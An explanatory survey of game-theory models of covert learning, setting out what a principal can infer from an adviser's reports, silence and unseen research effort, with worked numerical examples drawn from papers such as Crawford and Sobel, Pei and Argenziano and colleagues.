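# When an adviser learns in private: what a principal can infer from reports, silence and timing, and why the cost of learning matters

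## What can a principal see when an adviser learns in private?

In game theory and the economics of information, covert learning means that an adviser gathers information out of sight of a principal, who relies on the adviser's report to make a decision. Company boards rely on bankers in this way, patients on doctors, and health authorities on drug companies. In many papers, the principal is called the "receiver" or "decision maker", and the adviser is called the "sender", "expert" or "agent". Researchers use models of covert learning to study what a sensible principal can infer from a report, or from the lack of one, when the adviser chose both how much to find out and how much to pass on.

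Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, imagines an investment banker advising a chief executive on whether to acquire a firm. The banker has little idea what the firm is worth before putting a research team on it, and the team costs money. The chief executive later gets a recommendation, but she does not know how much research the team did or what it found. If the banker reports no findings, she cannot tell whether the team found anything.

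Closing one of these gaps in her knowledge can leave the others open. A timesheet would show her the adviser's hours but not the results. In the United States, FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions*, a rule for brokerage firms, covers the letters in which a bank gives its view on whether a deal is fair. If the bank knows that public shareholders will see the letter, it must disclose any significant fee that depends on the deal going through. It must also say whether it independently verified the company information on which the opinion substantially rests and, if so, describe what it verified. Shareholders therefore learn something about the bank's motive and a little about its effort. The rule does not require the bank to list everything it looked into or to disclose the findings it left out.

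Silence is the hardest case to interpret. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes a PhD candidate who goes on the job market without mentioning any response from a journal. An employer cannot tell whether she never submitted the paper, is still waiting for a reply, or was rejected. Advisers also choose what to look for as well as how long to look, so "how hard" an adviser searched is shorthand for both choices. In one example from *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a drug company decides which trials to run, and on which patients, and then submits only some of them. The health authority sees the design of the submitted trials, but not the design of the others or how many were run.

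### The basic terms

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, here whether the target firm is worth its price. A *prior* is a belief about the state before new information arrives, and a *posterior* is the belief afterwards. In most of these models both parties start with the same prior, but in *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) the adviser and principal openly hold different priors, although in the basic version they would want the same decision if they knew the state.

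*Bias* is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the one the principal would want given the same information. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, write it as a number, b. The state θ lies between 0 and 1, and the principal picks a decision y. The principal loses (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The adviser loses (y − θ − b)² plus the cost of its research, so it wants y to exceed θ by b. If the state is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the principal's best decision is 0.6 and the adviser's is 0.7. A banker who gets paid only if the deal closes has a cruder bias, and may want the purchase almost regardless of what the evidence shows.

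An adviser's report can be cheap talk or hard evidence. *Cheap talk*, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, costs nothing to send and cannot be checked by the principal, such as a banker's remark that the firm looks undervalued. *Hard evidence* is a finding that the adviser can withhold but cannot fake. Che and Kartik give documents, witnesses and mathematical proofs as examples. A banker who finds a signed supply contract can prove it by showing the contract, but a banker who finds none has no way to prove that.

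*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2023) defines learning as *covert* when the principal observes neither the investigation the adviser chose nor its result. Learning is *overt* when the principal observes the investigation but not the result. The difference matters in the model of Argenziano and colleagues, where the adviser runs n trials, each of which succeeds with probability θ. After k successes, the best estimate of θ is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes give an estimate of 0.67 if there were four trials but 0.33 if there were ten. The principal knows n when learning is overt, but when it is covert and she hears "three successes", she has to rely on her own estimate of n.

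### The conjecture about unseen effort

The principal can estimate how much research the adviser did by reasoning about its incentives. If she knows roughly what research costs the adviser and what the adviser stands to gain from a favourable report, she can work out how much research would be worthwhile for it. This estimate is her *conjecture*, a belief about unseen effort that she uses to interpret whatever the adviser sends.

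The classic statement is *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), which concerns managers rather than advisers. A manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers want to pay for talent, but they observe only output, and at first nobody knows how talented the manager is, not even the manager. So they work out how hard a manager in that position would choose to work, subtract that amount from output, and treat the remainder as a noisy measure of talent. If the manager secretly works one unit less than they expect, output falls by one unit, they subtract the same amount as before, and their estimate of talent drops. In equilibrium the manager cannot fool them, because they have already allowed for the effort. But the manager has to supply it anyway, because slacking would look like a lack of talent, a position Holmstrom compares to a rat race.

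The principal's conjecture therefore has to be correct in equilibrium, but it does not change when the adviser secretly does something else. Che and Kartik use separate symbols for the actual probability that the adviser obtains a signal, p, and the probability the principal expects, pᵉ. The principal's action after silence depends only on pᵉ. The adviser chooses the best p for itself while taking pᵉ as fixed, and the model then requires the two to be equal.

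If the principal cannot verify the adviser's messages, the adviser cannot simply report how much work it did, because a claim about effort is as hard to check as a claim about the state. Argenziano and colleagues prove that, when the adviser does not randomise its effort, it is enough to study equilibria in which the principal's belief about the number of trials stays the same whatever the adviser says. An adviser that secretly ran more or fewer trials still has to choose among the decisions that its messages already lead to. Hard evidence lets the adviser escape this limit, but only if it has some to disclose. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, a seller who secretly switches product tests and then discloses nothing gets the same price as if it had run the original test and disclosed nothing.

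The full solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, for which Pei lists four conditions. The adviser sends the report that serves it best, given what it has learned and how the principal will respond. It also chooses the research that serves it best after costs, given those responses. The principal makes the best decision given her posterior beliefs. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, wherever the rule applies.

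This is a lot of reasoning to expect of a chief executive, and field data rarely show what information people had when they decided. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2004) tested Holmström's mechanism in the laboratory in *An experimental test of career concerns*. They found that it worked and that participants' beliefs fitted the equilibrium requirements remarkably well. That is encouraging, though the theory they tested was about careers rather than advice.

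### What silence reveals: a small example

The numbers in this example are invented. A project is good with probability 0.5. If the project is good, an adviser who searches finds proof that it is good with probability 0.8. A bad project never yields such proof. The adviser wants the project to go ahead, so it discloses any proof it finds. The principal hears nothing.

Suppose she is sure that the adviser searched. Out of 100 such projects, 50 are bad, and all of those end in silence. Of the 50 good ones, 40 yield proof and 10 end in silence. So 10 of the 60 silent projects are good, and after silence her posterior that the project is good is about 0.17. If she is sure that the adviser did not search, she learns nothing from silence and her belief stays at 0.5.

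For the case in between, suppose the principal thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser searched, regardless of whether the project is good. The 100 projects fall into four groups of 25: good and searched, good and not searched, bad and searched, bad and not searched. The adviser finds proof for 20 of the 25 good projects searched. Of the 80 projects on which the adviser is silent, 30 are good, so the principal's posterior probability that such a project is good is 0.375. The adviser searched 30 of those 80 projects, 5 good and 25 bad.

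| Principal's belief about the search beforehand | Chance the project is good, after silence | Chance the adviser searched, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly happened | 0.17 | 1 |
| As likely as not | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| It certainly did not happen | 0.5 | 0 |

Silence lowers both the principal's belief that the project is good and her belief that the adviser searched. The two figures in the middle row match only because both beliefs started at 0.5. Silence shrinks one of the four groups, the good projects that the adviser searched, from 25 to 5, and leaves the others unchanged. As a result, each belief now depends on the other. The principal's belief that the project is good would fall to 0.17 if she later learned that the adviser had searched, and return to 0.5 if she learned that it had been idle.

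*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in a model of firms that pay experts for verifiable data. An expert who assigns a state probability μ and searches for proof of it with effort q finds that proof with probability μq, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expert also chooses in private which of two states to try to prove, and that choice can reverse the meaning of silence. If the adviser in the example had been certain to search for proof that the project was bad, with the same success rate, silence would have raised the probability of a good project from 0.5 to 0.83.

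So far we have assumed the principal's belief about whether the adviser searches. To derive it, suppose the adviser's payoff equals the principal's posterior that the project is good, and a search costs 0.1 on the same scale. If she expects no search, silence leaves her posterior at 0.5. An adviser that searched in secret would find proof with probability 0.4 and raise her posterior to 1, and would otherwise stay silent and still get 0.5. Its average payoff would be 0.7 before the search cost, a gain of 0.2, which exceeds the cost of 0.1. The adviser would therefore search, and her expectation would be wrong. If she instead expects a search, silence lowers her posterior to 0.17. The adviser then gets 0.5 on average before the cost if it searches and 0.17 if it doesn't, so it searches and her expectation is correct.

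The adviser gains nothing by searching. Its average is still 0.5, as it would be if searching were impossible, and it has spent 0.1 on the search. DeMarzo and colleagues find the same in their more general model, where sellers pay for tests that on average do not raise the price they get. Such a seller would rather take no test if buyers could see the choice of test. Likewise, if the principal could see that the adviser had not searched, the adviser would keep its 0.5 and save the 0.1. If the principal could not see this, it would treat the adviser's silence as bad news and put the project at 0.17, while the adviser itself would put it at 0.5. The adviser could say that it never looked, but the principal could not verify the claim.

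A conjecture of one half can arise in the same way if advisers have different search costs that the principal can't observe. Suppose a search costs half of all advisers 0.1 and the other half 0.4. In the middle row of the table, searching raises an adviser's average payoff from 0.375 to 0.625. Only the low-cost half search, because the gain of 0.25 is more than 0.1 but less than 0.4.

### Cost and proof

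Two assumptions do most to change the answers, namely what learning costs the adviser and whether the principal can check what it says.

Some models make learning free. Escudé's adviser can learn whatever it likes, while Arieli and Stewart's faces a random limit on the number of experiments it can run, which only it observes. If such an adviser doesn't learn something it could have learned, the reason is either how the principal would react or the limit. When learning is costly, the adviser also has to weigh the benefit of each further detail against its cost, which changes what it sets out to learn as well as how much. Even a tiny cost can matter. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) finds that as the cost of gathering evidence shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the one that is worst for both sides among those possible when evidence is free.

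Checkability is a matter of degree. Escudé describes it by listing the messages available to an adviser that has learned that the state is high with probability s. If the list contains only the truth, the adviser has to report exactly what it found. If the list is the same for every s, the messages are cheap talk. Ratings are an intermediate case, in which an adviser can prove which grade a product falls in but not where it stands within the grade. Under cheap talk, the principal has to judge whether a message is informative. With hard evidence she knows that it is, but she still has to interpret silence. Silence would be easy to interpret if she knew that the adviser held evidence, since she could then assume the worst of any adviser that kept quiet, an argument known as unravelling.

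Whether learning is costly and whether reports can be verified are separate assumptions. Pei combines costly learning with cheap talk, as do Argenziano and colleagues. Che and Kartik combine costly learning with hard evidence, and Arieli and Stewart combine hard evidence with free experiments. A real takeover usually involves both talk and evidence. The research costs money, the banker's view of the price is cheap talk, and the supply contract in the appendix is hard evidence that the chief executive can have her lawyers read.

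## If the adviser can only talk, does it report all it learned?

Suppose the banker has no contract to show and can only tell the chief executive what it thinks the firm is worth. If it wants her to bid more than she would want to, it has a reason to overstate the firm's value. How much she can still learn depends on how the banker got its information. An adviser that knows the state from the start, at no cost, withholds part of what it knows. But Pei proves that when learning is costly, the adviser passes on everything it learns, under fairly general conditions and however biased it is. The bias instead affects what the adviser chooses to find out.

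### An adviser that already knows

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an adviser that knows more than the principal from the start. Take the quadratic losses described earlier, a bias b of 1/16 (0.0625), and a state that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which the adviser sees exactly.

The adviser's reports cannot reveal exactly what it saw. If the principal believed every report, an adviser that saw 0.5 would report 0.5625 and get the decision it wants. If she corrected for this by subtracting 0.0625, the adviser would add 0.125 instead.

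Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" for values below 0.375 and "high" for values above it. The principal then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.1875 after "low" and 0.6875 after "high". An adviser that sees exactly 0.375 wants a decision of 0.4375, which is halfway between those two, so it does not care which word it uses. It prefers the lower decision if it sees a smaller value and the higher decision if it sees a larger one, so it never gains by using the wrong word.

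With more than two intervals, the same indifference must hold at every line. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.25 for a bias of 1/16. Since the lengths must add up to 1, at most three intervals fit, with lengths of 1/12, 1/3 and 7/12. Low reports are therefore more precise than high ones, as one might expect when the adviser is tempted to exaggerate upwards.

Crawford and Sobel show that equilibria take this interval form in a much broader class of cases. Under further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the adviser sees the state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

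In this model, a principal who hears "high" knows that the adviser has an exact figure in mind, but she cannot learn it by talking to the adviser.

### Why a paying adviser holds nothing back

Pei's adviser starts out knowing only what the principal knows and buys information in secret. It chooses a *partition*, which divides the possible states into cells, and then learns which cell the true state is in. A banker might commission a study that sorts the target firm into one of three cells: worth less than $80 million, worth $80 million to $100 million, or worth more. A coarser partition merges some of these cells. If it merged the first two, the banker would learn only whether the firm is worth more than $100 million.

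Pei assumes that if the adviser can choose a study, modelled as a partition of the states, it can also choose any coarser partition at a strictly lower cost. He puts almost no restriction on the set of states or on either side's preferences. He proves that the principal and adviser hold the same beliefs after the report, which he calls full communication, in every equilibrium where the adviser does not randomise over what to research.

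1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the adviser's study distinguishes two cells, A and B, and that the same message is a best choice for it after either finding.
2. The adviser could instead buy the study that merges A and B, send that message whenever the state is in the merged cell, and otherwise behave as before. The first assumption guarantees that this study is on offer.
3. The principal does not see the switch, so she responds to every message exactly as she did before. The message was already a best choice after A and after B, so the adviser does as well out of her decisions as it did with the finer study.
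4. The merged study costs less. The adviser is therefore better off switching, and the original plan cannot have been part of an equilibrium.
5. It follows that no two findings share a message. The principal's conjecture about the study is correct in equilibrium, so she can work back from the message to the finding. She began with the same prior as the adviser, and she ends with the same posterior.

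If the banker would say "don't buy" whether the firm was worth $70 million or $90 million, it has no reason to pay to find out which. This reasoning doesn't depend on the adviser's preferences, so the result holds for any bias. But a very biased adviser may find no study worth buying, since the principal would not act on its report. It then communicates fully only because it has learned nothing, so the principal learns nothing either.

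### How cost changes which reports are precise

To find out what such an adviser chooses to learn, Pei returns to the uniform state and quadratic losses. He sets the cost of a partition at c × (1 − the sum of the cubed cell sizes), so learning nothing costs nothing and cutting the range in half costs 0.75c. Pei chose this formula to make a partition's cost proportional to its value, meaning the amount by which it would reduce a decision maker's average loss. The cost is 12c times the value.

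The adviser always divides the possible states into cells that are intervals, and learns which cell contains the true state. If a cell consisted of scattered pieces, the adviser could rearrange the cells into consecutive intervals of the same sizes. The cost of learning would be the same, and the principal's decisions would match the states better.

The lengths of the intervals follow from a short calculation. Take a line between two neighbouring intervals, with length L on its left and R on its right. The principal's decisions are the two midpoints, so they lie L/2 below the line and R/2 above it, while the adviser's ideal decision for a state on the line lies b above it. Moving the line slightly to the right swaps the upper decision for the lower one on a sliver of states and also changes the price of the study. At the best position these two effects cancel:

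(R/2 − b)² − (L/2 + b)² = 3c(R² − L²)

Dividing both sides by R + L and rearranging gives

R − L = 4b / (1 − 12c)

When c is zero, the difference in length between neighbouring intervals is 4b, as in Crawford and Sobel. The difference grows as c rises towards 1/12. Beyond 1/12 it is negative, so each interval must be shorter than the one below it. With two intervals, the boundary between them is at 1/2 − 2b/(1 − 12c). The table gives its position and the principal's average loss for a bias of 1/16.

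| Cost parameter c | Line between "low" and "high" | Decision after "low" | Decision after "high" | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adviser knows the state) | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.688 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.336 | 0.168 | 0.668 | 0.028 |
| 0.0625 to about 0.104 | no informative equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.15 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.828 | 0.027 |

When the cost of learning is 0.02, "high" covers about two thirds of the range, so "low" is the more precise report. At a cost of 0.15, the upwardly biased adviser is instead more precise when it recommends the high decision it favours.

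The reason is that the adviser places the line in secret and cares about both the decisions it will get for states near the line and the cost of the study. An even split costs the most, so moving the line away from 0.5 in either direction saves money.

When research costs little, the line lies below 0.5, and the adviser could save money by moving it further left. But if it cared only about the decision, the adviser would move the line right and say "low" more often, because at 0.336 its ideal decision is about 0.398, which is closer to 0.168, the decision after "low", than to 0.668. The line sits where these two incentives balance. As c rises, the saving grows and the balance point moves left, until the "low" interval disappears at a cost of 0.0625.

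At a cost of 0.15, the line is at 0.656, where the adviser's ideal decision is 0.719. That is much closer to 0.828 than to 0.328, so the adviser is strongly tempted to move the line left and say "high" more often. But moving it left brings it closer to an even split, which costs more, and the extra cost cancels the temptation. Pei calls this a commitment effect, because the cost of research keeps the adviser from quietly lowering its standard for a "high" report. Costs between 0.0625 and 0.104 are too high to keep a line below 0.5 in place and too low to keep one above it in place. If the cost exceeds 1/6, the adviser does better to skip the research.

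The reversal occurs only when c is above 1/12, where the study costs more than the information is worth. With c at 0.15, the adviser's average loss, including the cost of research, is about 0.132. There is always another equilibrium in which the principal ignores the adviser and the adviser does no research. Its loss there is only 0.087, so an adviser with any say in which equilibrium is played would have reason to avoid the one with research. In that equilibrium, the adviser does the study because the principal expects it to. Her decisions will be 0.328 or 0.828 whatever it does in secret, and without research it would have to pick one of them blind, for an average loss of 0.138. The sellers in DeMarzo and colleagues' model are in a similar position, since they pay for tests that on average do not raise their price. Pei finds that the reversal also holds for a wider class of cost functions,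 including one based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of information.

### The same report from two kinds of adviser

As c falls towards zero, the line moves back towards 0.375. When research has a tiny cost, the principal hears almost the same reports and makes almost the same decisions as when the adviser knows the state at no cost, even though what the adviser knows is very different in the two cases.

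Suppose the state is 0.9. Both advisers say "high", and the principal chooses about 0.69 in either case. The adviser that knows the state knows this is too low even for the principal, who would choose 0.9 if she knew the state too. It cannot convince her by saying "0.9", because an adviser that had seen 0.8 would want a decision of 0.8625 and so would also say "0.9". The adviser that paid for its research knows only that the state is above the line, so its best estimate is about 0.69, the same as hers.

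Suppose the principal could later read the adviser's files. She would find an exact figure if the adviser knew the state, but nothing beyond the report if learning was costly. She can't tell from the report alone which kind of adviser she has, so she needs to know whether each further detail had a cost. When learning is free and secret, an adviser loses nothing by learning more, and Lyu and Suen (2022) note in *Information Design in Cheap Talk* that one can then treat the adviser as fully informed without loss of generality. Even a tiny cost changes this, and Whitmeyer and Zhang find a similar jump to very coarse learning when the adviser discloses hard evidence.

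### Where the proof breaks down

Pei's theorem covers advisers that settle on a single research plan. Suppose a banker sometimes checked whether the firm was worth more than $80 million and sometimes whether it was worth more than $100 million, and said "buy" whenever the answer was yes. The chief executive would hear the same word for two different findings and could not tell which study the banker had run. Pei shows that full communication can fail when the adviser randomises in this way, though the adviser still never uses the same message for two findings of the same study.

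The theorem also requires that the adviser can buy less detail for less money. Some research doesn't allow this. For example, a laboratory may charge a fixed fee for an exact reading, with no discount for a client who only wants to know whether the reading is above 0.375. Suppose the adviser in the numerical example must either pay such a fee to learn the state exactly or learn nothing. If the principal expects it to buy the test and chooses 0.1875 after "low" and 0.6875 after "high", the test reduces the adviser's average loss from 0.099 to 0.029, so the adviser will buy it at any fee below 0.07. It will then report only "low" or "high", withholding most of what it learned.

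Austen-Smith modelled this kind of all-or-nothing learning in 1994, although Escudé points out that the adviser in that model could prove it was informed. In the model by Argenziano and colleagues, the adviser chooses how many trials to run and also cannot merge its findings at will.

Pei also assumes that the adviser has no other use for what it learns and starts with no special knowledge. Many real advisers don't meet both conditions. A bank that trades on its own account may want to know whether the firm is worth $70 million or $90 million, even if it would tell the client "don't buy" in both cases. If the distinction is worth more to its traders than it costs to learn, merging the two findings no longer saves the bank anything overall, and step 4 of the proof fails. A banker with twenty years in the industry already has some relevant knowledge before the deal, and the Crawford and Sobel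 model describes that part of the banker's knowledge better.

The proof also works only if the research is secret. Step 3 relies on the principal interpreting each message the same way when the adviser switches to a coarser study. If she could see the switch, she would reinterpret the messages, and the adviser might get decisions it likes less. If that loss outweighs what the adviser saves on research, it has reason to learn details that it will not fully pass on. In the abstract of a 2013 seminar on an early version of the paper, Pei adds that monitoring the research can reduce the adviser's incentive to do any. A chief executive who insists on seeing the banker's research plan could end up with a banker that knows more than it says, or one that has done less research.

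### When the principal can see the study

Seeing the study can also help her a great deal, because the adviser can then credibly limit what it learns. Suppose the bias is still 1/16, research is free, and the adviser publicly restricts itself to learning which fifth of the range contains the state. The principal's decisions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the adviser learns that the state is in the middle fifth, it expects the state to be 0.5 and wants a decision of 0.5625. That is closer to 0.5 than to 0.7, so it tells the truth, and the same holds in the other fifths. The principal's average loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.020 in the best equilibrium with an adviser that knows the state exactly.

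A fully informed adviser could not keep to this arrangement. If it saw a state of 0.59, it would want 0.6525 and would claim that the state was in the next fifth up. The arrangement would also fail if research were free but secret, because the adviser would move the line between the third and fourth brackets from 0.6 to 0.5375. Better information lets the adviser make more precise statements but makes them less credible. Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025), in *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, analyse this trade-off in general and work out when an adviser strictly gains from an imperfect signal. Arieli (2024), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, shows that blurring a fully informed adviser's knowledge can leave both sides better off.

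Lyu and Suen study public learning with two possible states and a finite list of decisions. Their adviser openly commits to an experiment, which is free, then sees the result in private and can say anything about it. The principal can reach any outcome that is possible with a fully informed adviser, because the adviser can choose an experiment that tells it only what it would have reported anyway. Some other outcomes are possible only with a deliberately limited adviser, because a fully informed one would be tempted to use its extra knowledge. The same outcomes are possible in both cases when the adviser's preferences over decisions do not depend on the state, like those of a banker that wants the sale whatever the firm is worth.

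Lyu and Suen also find that whether talk is informative depends more on how the adviser's and principal's payoffs from a decision change with the state than on whether the two rank the decisions in the same order. If those payoffs change in opposite directions, the adviser can convey nothing, even if both sides rank the decisions identically in one of the states. If both sides want the same decision in one state, say to walk away from a worthless firm, then under mild conditions the best experiment can prove that the firm is worthless, though some worthless firms may still get an inconclusive result.

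In this setting the adviser can conceal some of what it learned, but it never needs to. Lyu and Suen show that for every equilibrium in which the adviser blurs its report, there is another with the same outcome in which it runs a blurrier experiment and reports the result truthfully. Pei's theorem is stronger, ruling out concealment in every equilibrium without randomised research. Kreutzkamp (2022), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Cheap-Talk Games*, studies costly learning that the principal can observe, and finds that in efficient equilibria the adviser generally reveals all it acquired. This fits the logic of Pei's proof, since learning a distinction that is never passed on to the principal adds to the adviser's costs without any benefit.

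Kreutzkamp also finds that dividing the states into intervals, with one finding for each, is not always optimal. In her model, the best research can be a mixture of "bi-pooling" policies. These also split the range into intervals, but each interval may produce either of two findings, and the states behind the two can overlap. The simple intervals in Pei's example therefore depend partly on his assumption that the adviser learns through partitions whose cost depends only on the sizes of the cells.

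Escudé shows that an adviser may report everything it learns even when learning is secret and free. His adviser is never worse off when the principal is more optimistic, and it can prove some of its claims. Suppose one message proves that the state is good with a probability of at least 0.5. If the principal took that message to mean 0.8, the adviser could secretly do weaker research that only just justified the message, and could then send it more often. The principal therefore assumes the weakest finding that the message allows. In equilibrium this assumption is correct, so she learns everything the adviser found. This result requires a message that, even when read this sceptically, leads the principal to treat the adviser better than she would have at the outset. Talk without proof never meets this condition. If an adviser with these preferences can only talk, there is always an equilibrium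 in which it learns and reports nothing, and no other equilibrium gives it a higher payoff.

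## Can the principal tell how much the adviser searched?

To infer the adviser's finding from a report, the principal needs to know what research the adviser did. In the model of Argenziano and colleagues, the adviser buys n yes-or-no trials at a cost of c each, then reports to the principal. When learning is covert, the principal has to infer n from the adviser's incentives. Several values of n are usually consistent with those incentives, and the highest can exceed the number of trials she would have bought for herself.

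### Why she can ignore claims of diligence

Argenziano and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3 that the principal loses nothing by ignoring unproven claims about how many trials the adviser ran.

Suppose that in some equilibrium the adviser always runs four trials, but the message "I ran ten trials and nine succeeded" would convince the principal that it had run ten. The adviser never sends this message. Now suppose the principal instead responds to it as she would to a message the adviser does send, such as "four successes". This change gives the adviser no new options and may remove one. Running four trials and reporting them in the usual way was its best plan before, so it still is. The research, reports and decisions stay the same, so every outcome that is possible when the principal listens to claims about effort is also possible when she ignores them.

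Some outcomes are possible only if she ignores these claims, so the converse is false. The lemma also assumes that the adviser settles on one number of trials. If it sometimes ran two and sometimes four, the principal could learn something from its message about how many it had run. The lemma applies only to claims without proof. Argenziano and colleagues leave open what would happen if an adviser that learned in secret could later prove how many trials it had run.

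### Ignoring an adviser that did too little

If learning is overt and the adviser reports every result, the principal's average loss after n trials is 1/(6(n + 2)). With no trials it is 0.083. The first trial reduces it by 0.028, the second by 0.014 and the third by 0.008. If she ran the trials herself at a cost of 0.01 each, she would therefore stop after two, with an average loss of 0.042.

The principal can get more than two trials out of an adviser that pays for them. The following example is not in the paper, but its numbers come from the paper's formulas. Suppose the adviser has no bias, and the principal will ignore its report and choose 0.5 unless it runs exactly six trials. If the adviser runs six, it loses 0.021 because the decision is still imprecise and spends 0.06 on research, a total of 0.081. Its best alternative is to run none and lose 0.083. So it runs six, and the principal's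 average loss falls to 1/48, half of what it would be if she did the research herself. She could not get seven, because the adviser's total would rise to 0.089, more than it would lose by running none.

It is less clear that she would carry out the threat. If the adviser had run five trials, listening would cut her loss from 0.083 to 0.024, and both sides would be better off. Ignoring the report is still consistent with equilibrium, because an adviser who expects to be ignored has no reason to say anything informative, and she is then right to ignore it. But if the two could talk it over, they would probably not stay in that equilibrium. If the principal would listen carefully after any number of trials, the unbiased adviser would run two, the same number she would run herself.

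The threat is more believable when it is a standing rule. Argenziano and colleagues give the example of Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data. A judge who finds that an expert has not met this requirement typically disqualifies the expert instead of allowing limited testimony.

### Answers that fit only the expected research

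When learning is covert, the principal doesn't know how many trials an adviser ran, so she cannot punish it for running too few. But if the adviser secretly runs a different number from the one she expects, it gets decisions that do not suit its research.

In the paper's simplest example, a trial costs 1/35, slightly more than it would be worth to the principal, so she would not run any herself. If she expects the adviser to run one, she chooses 1/3 when it reports a failure and 2/3 when it reports a success. An unbiased adviser that skipped the trial would want her to choose 1/2, but no message leads to that decision. It would have to pick 1/3 or 2/3 without evidence, for an average loss of 0.111, compared with 0.084 if it runs the trial, including the trial's cost. So it runs the trial, and so does an adviser with an upward bias of up to 17/210, or about 0.08. Pei's adviser was in the same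 position when research cost more than it was worth.

An adviser may also be tempted to do some research, but less than the principal expects. As in the earlier example, the cost is 0.01 and the adviser has no bias. If the principal expects three trials, her possible decisions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the adviser's average loss, including research costs.

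| Trials the adviser runs | Adviser's loss if her decisions could adjust | Adviser's loss if her decisions suit three trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.072 |

The adviser would run two trials if the principal's decisions could adjust, but with the four fixed decisions it does better to run three. After one success and one failure in two trials, its best estimate is 0.5, but the closest available decisions are 0.4 and 0.6. The principal's average loss is 1/30, or 0.033, which is lower than the 0.042 she would get from her own research but higher than the 0.021 she could get with the overt threat. She cannot get four fully reported trials this way, because if she expected four, the adviser would lose 0.068 by running them but only 0.066 by secretly stopping at three.

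This equilibrium exists only because the principal ignores claims about effort. An adviser that ran two trials could say so and ask for a decision of 0.5. The principal would have little reason to suspect a trick, because an unbiased adviser that had run three trials would never prefer 0.5 to the decision it could already get. But if she agreed to such requests, the adviser would run only two trials. Ignoring these claims is easy to justify when the adviser has a strong motive to mislead her, but much harder here.

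Argenziano and colleagues give general conditions under which the adviser runs one more trial than the principal would. If she would run n herself, the adviser runs n + 1 and reports them in full when

1/(6(n + 2)(n + 3)) < c < 1/(6(n + 1)(n + 3))

and the bias is at most 1/(4(n + 3)). When n is 4 or less, a larger bias can also lower the upper limit on c. For n = 2, the cost has to lie between 0.0083 and 0.0111, although the principal would run two trials herself at any cost from 0.0083 to 0.0139. In the upper part of that range, a trial costs so much that the adviser may prefer to drop one. At a cost of 0.01, the conditions hold for any bias below 0.05. They are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's numerical calculations find the same advantage over a wider range of costs and biases.

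Bias does more harm when research is secret. With the bias of 1/16 from the earlier examples, an adviser whose principal expected three trials would secretly stop at two. Under overt learning, the threat could still get six trials from the same adviser, and the adviser would report them all truthfully. An adviser reports truthfully as long as its bias is no more than half the gap between neighbouring decisions. After six trials that gap is 1/8, so a bias of 1/16 is just small enough. However, Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the principal always prefers covert learning in their model of hard evidence.

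Incentives also do not determine a single level of effort. In the example without bias, the principal would be right to expect any number of trials from none to three. Whichever number she expected, her decisions would suit that amount of research, and the adviser could not gain by doing more or less. Two and three trials are the most likely outcomes because both sides prefer two to one or none, but the adviser prefers two and the principal prefers three.

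This pattern holds whenever the bias is small (at most about 0.054 if a trial costs 0.01). In the adviser's preferred equilibrium, the decision is exactly as precise as it would be if the principal did the research. It is more precise in every other Pareto-efficient equilibrium, meaning one that cannot be swapped for another without making one side worse off.

The principal can do worse by handing the decision to the adviser than by keeping it. An adviser that makes the decision can fit it to whatever it has learned, so it no longer has a reason to run the extra trial. With a cost of 0.01 per trial and a bias of 0.04, it would run two trials and then add its bias, leaving the principal with an average loss of 0.043. If she kept the decision and expected three trials, her average loss would be 0.033. Wouter Dessein (2002) and others found that handing over the decision beats asking for advice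 when the adviser already knows the state, but here the adviser still has to learn about it.

These results assume that the adviser orders all its trials in one batch. If it could look at each result before deciding whether to run another trial, the number it ran would depend on what it found, and the principal's inference would be more complicated.

### Removing the safe answer

In these examples, the gaps between the principal's decisions arise in equilibrium, but a principal who can bind herself in advance can create such gaps deliberately. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) illustrates this with an adviser that wants the same decision as the principal but bears the cost of research alone.

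The state is low, middle or high, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and each state has a matching action. The adviser and the principal each lose nothing if the action matches the state, 4 if it is one step away, and 16 if it is two steps away. Without research, the middle action is the safe choice, with an average loss of 3. Learning the state reduces that loss to zero, so it is worth up to 3 to the adviser.

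Now suppose the principal bans the middle action. An uninformed adviser must choose one of the extremes, for an average loss of 7. An informed adviser loses 1 on average, because the ban hurts it only when the state is in the middle. Research is therefore worth 6 to the adviser. If it costs between 3 and 6, the ban leads to research that would not otherwise happen and cuts the principal's average loss from 3 to 1. But the adviser bears the cost of the research, and their combined payoff rises only if that cost is less than 4.

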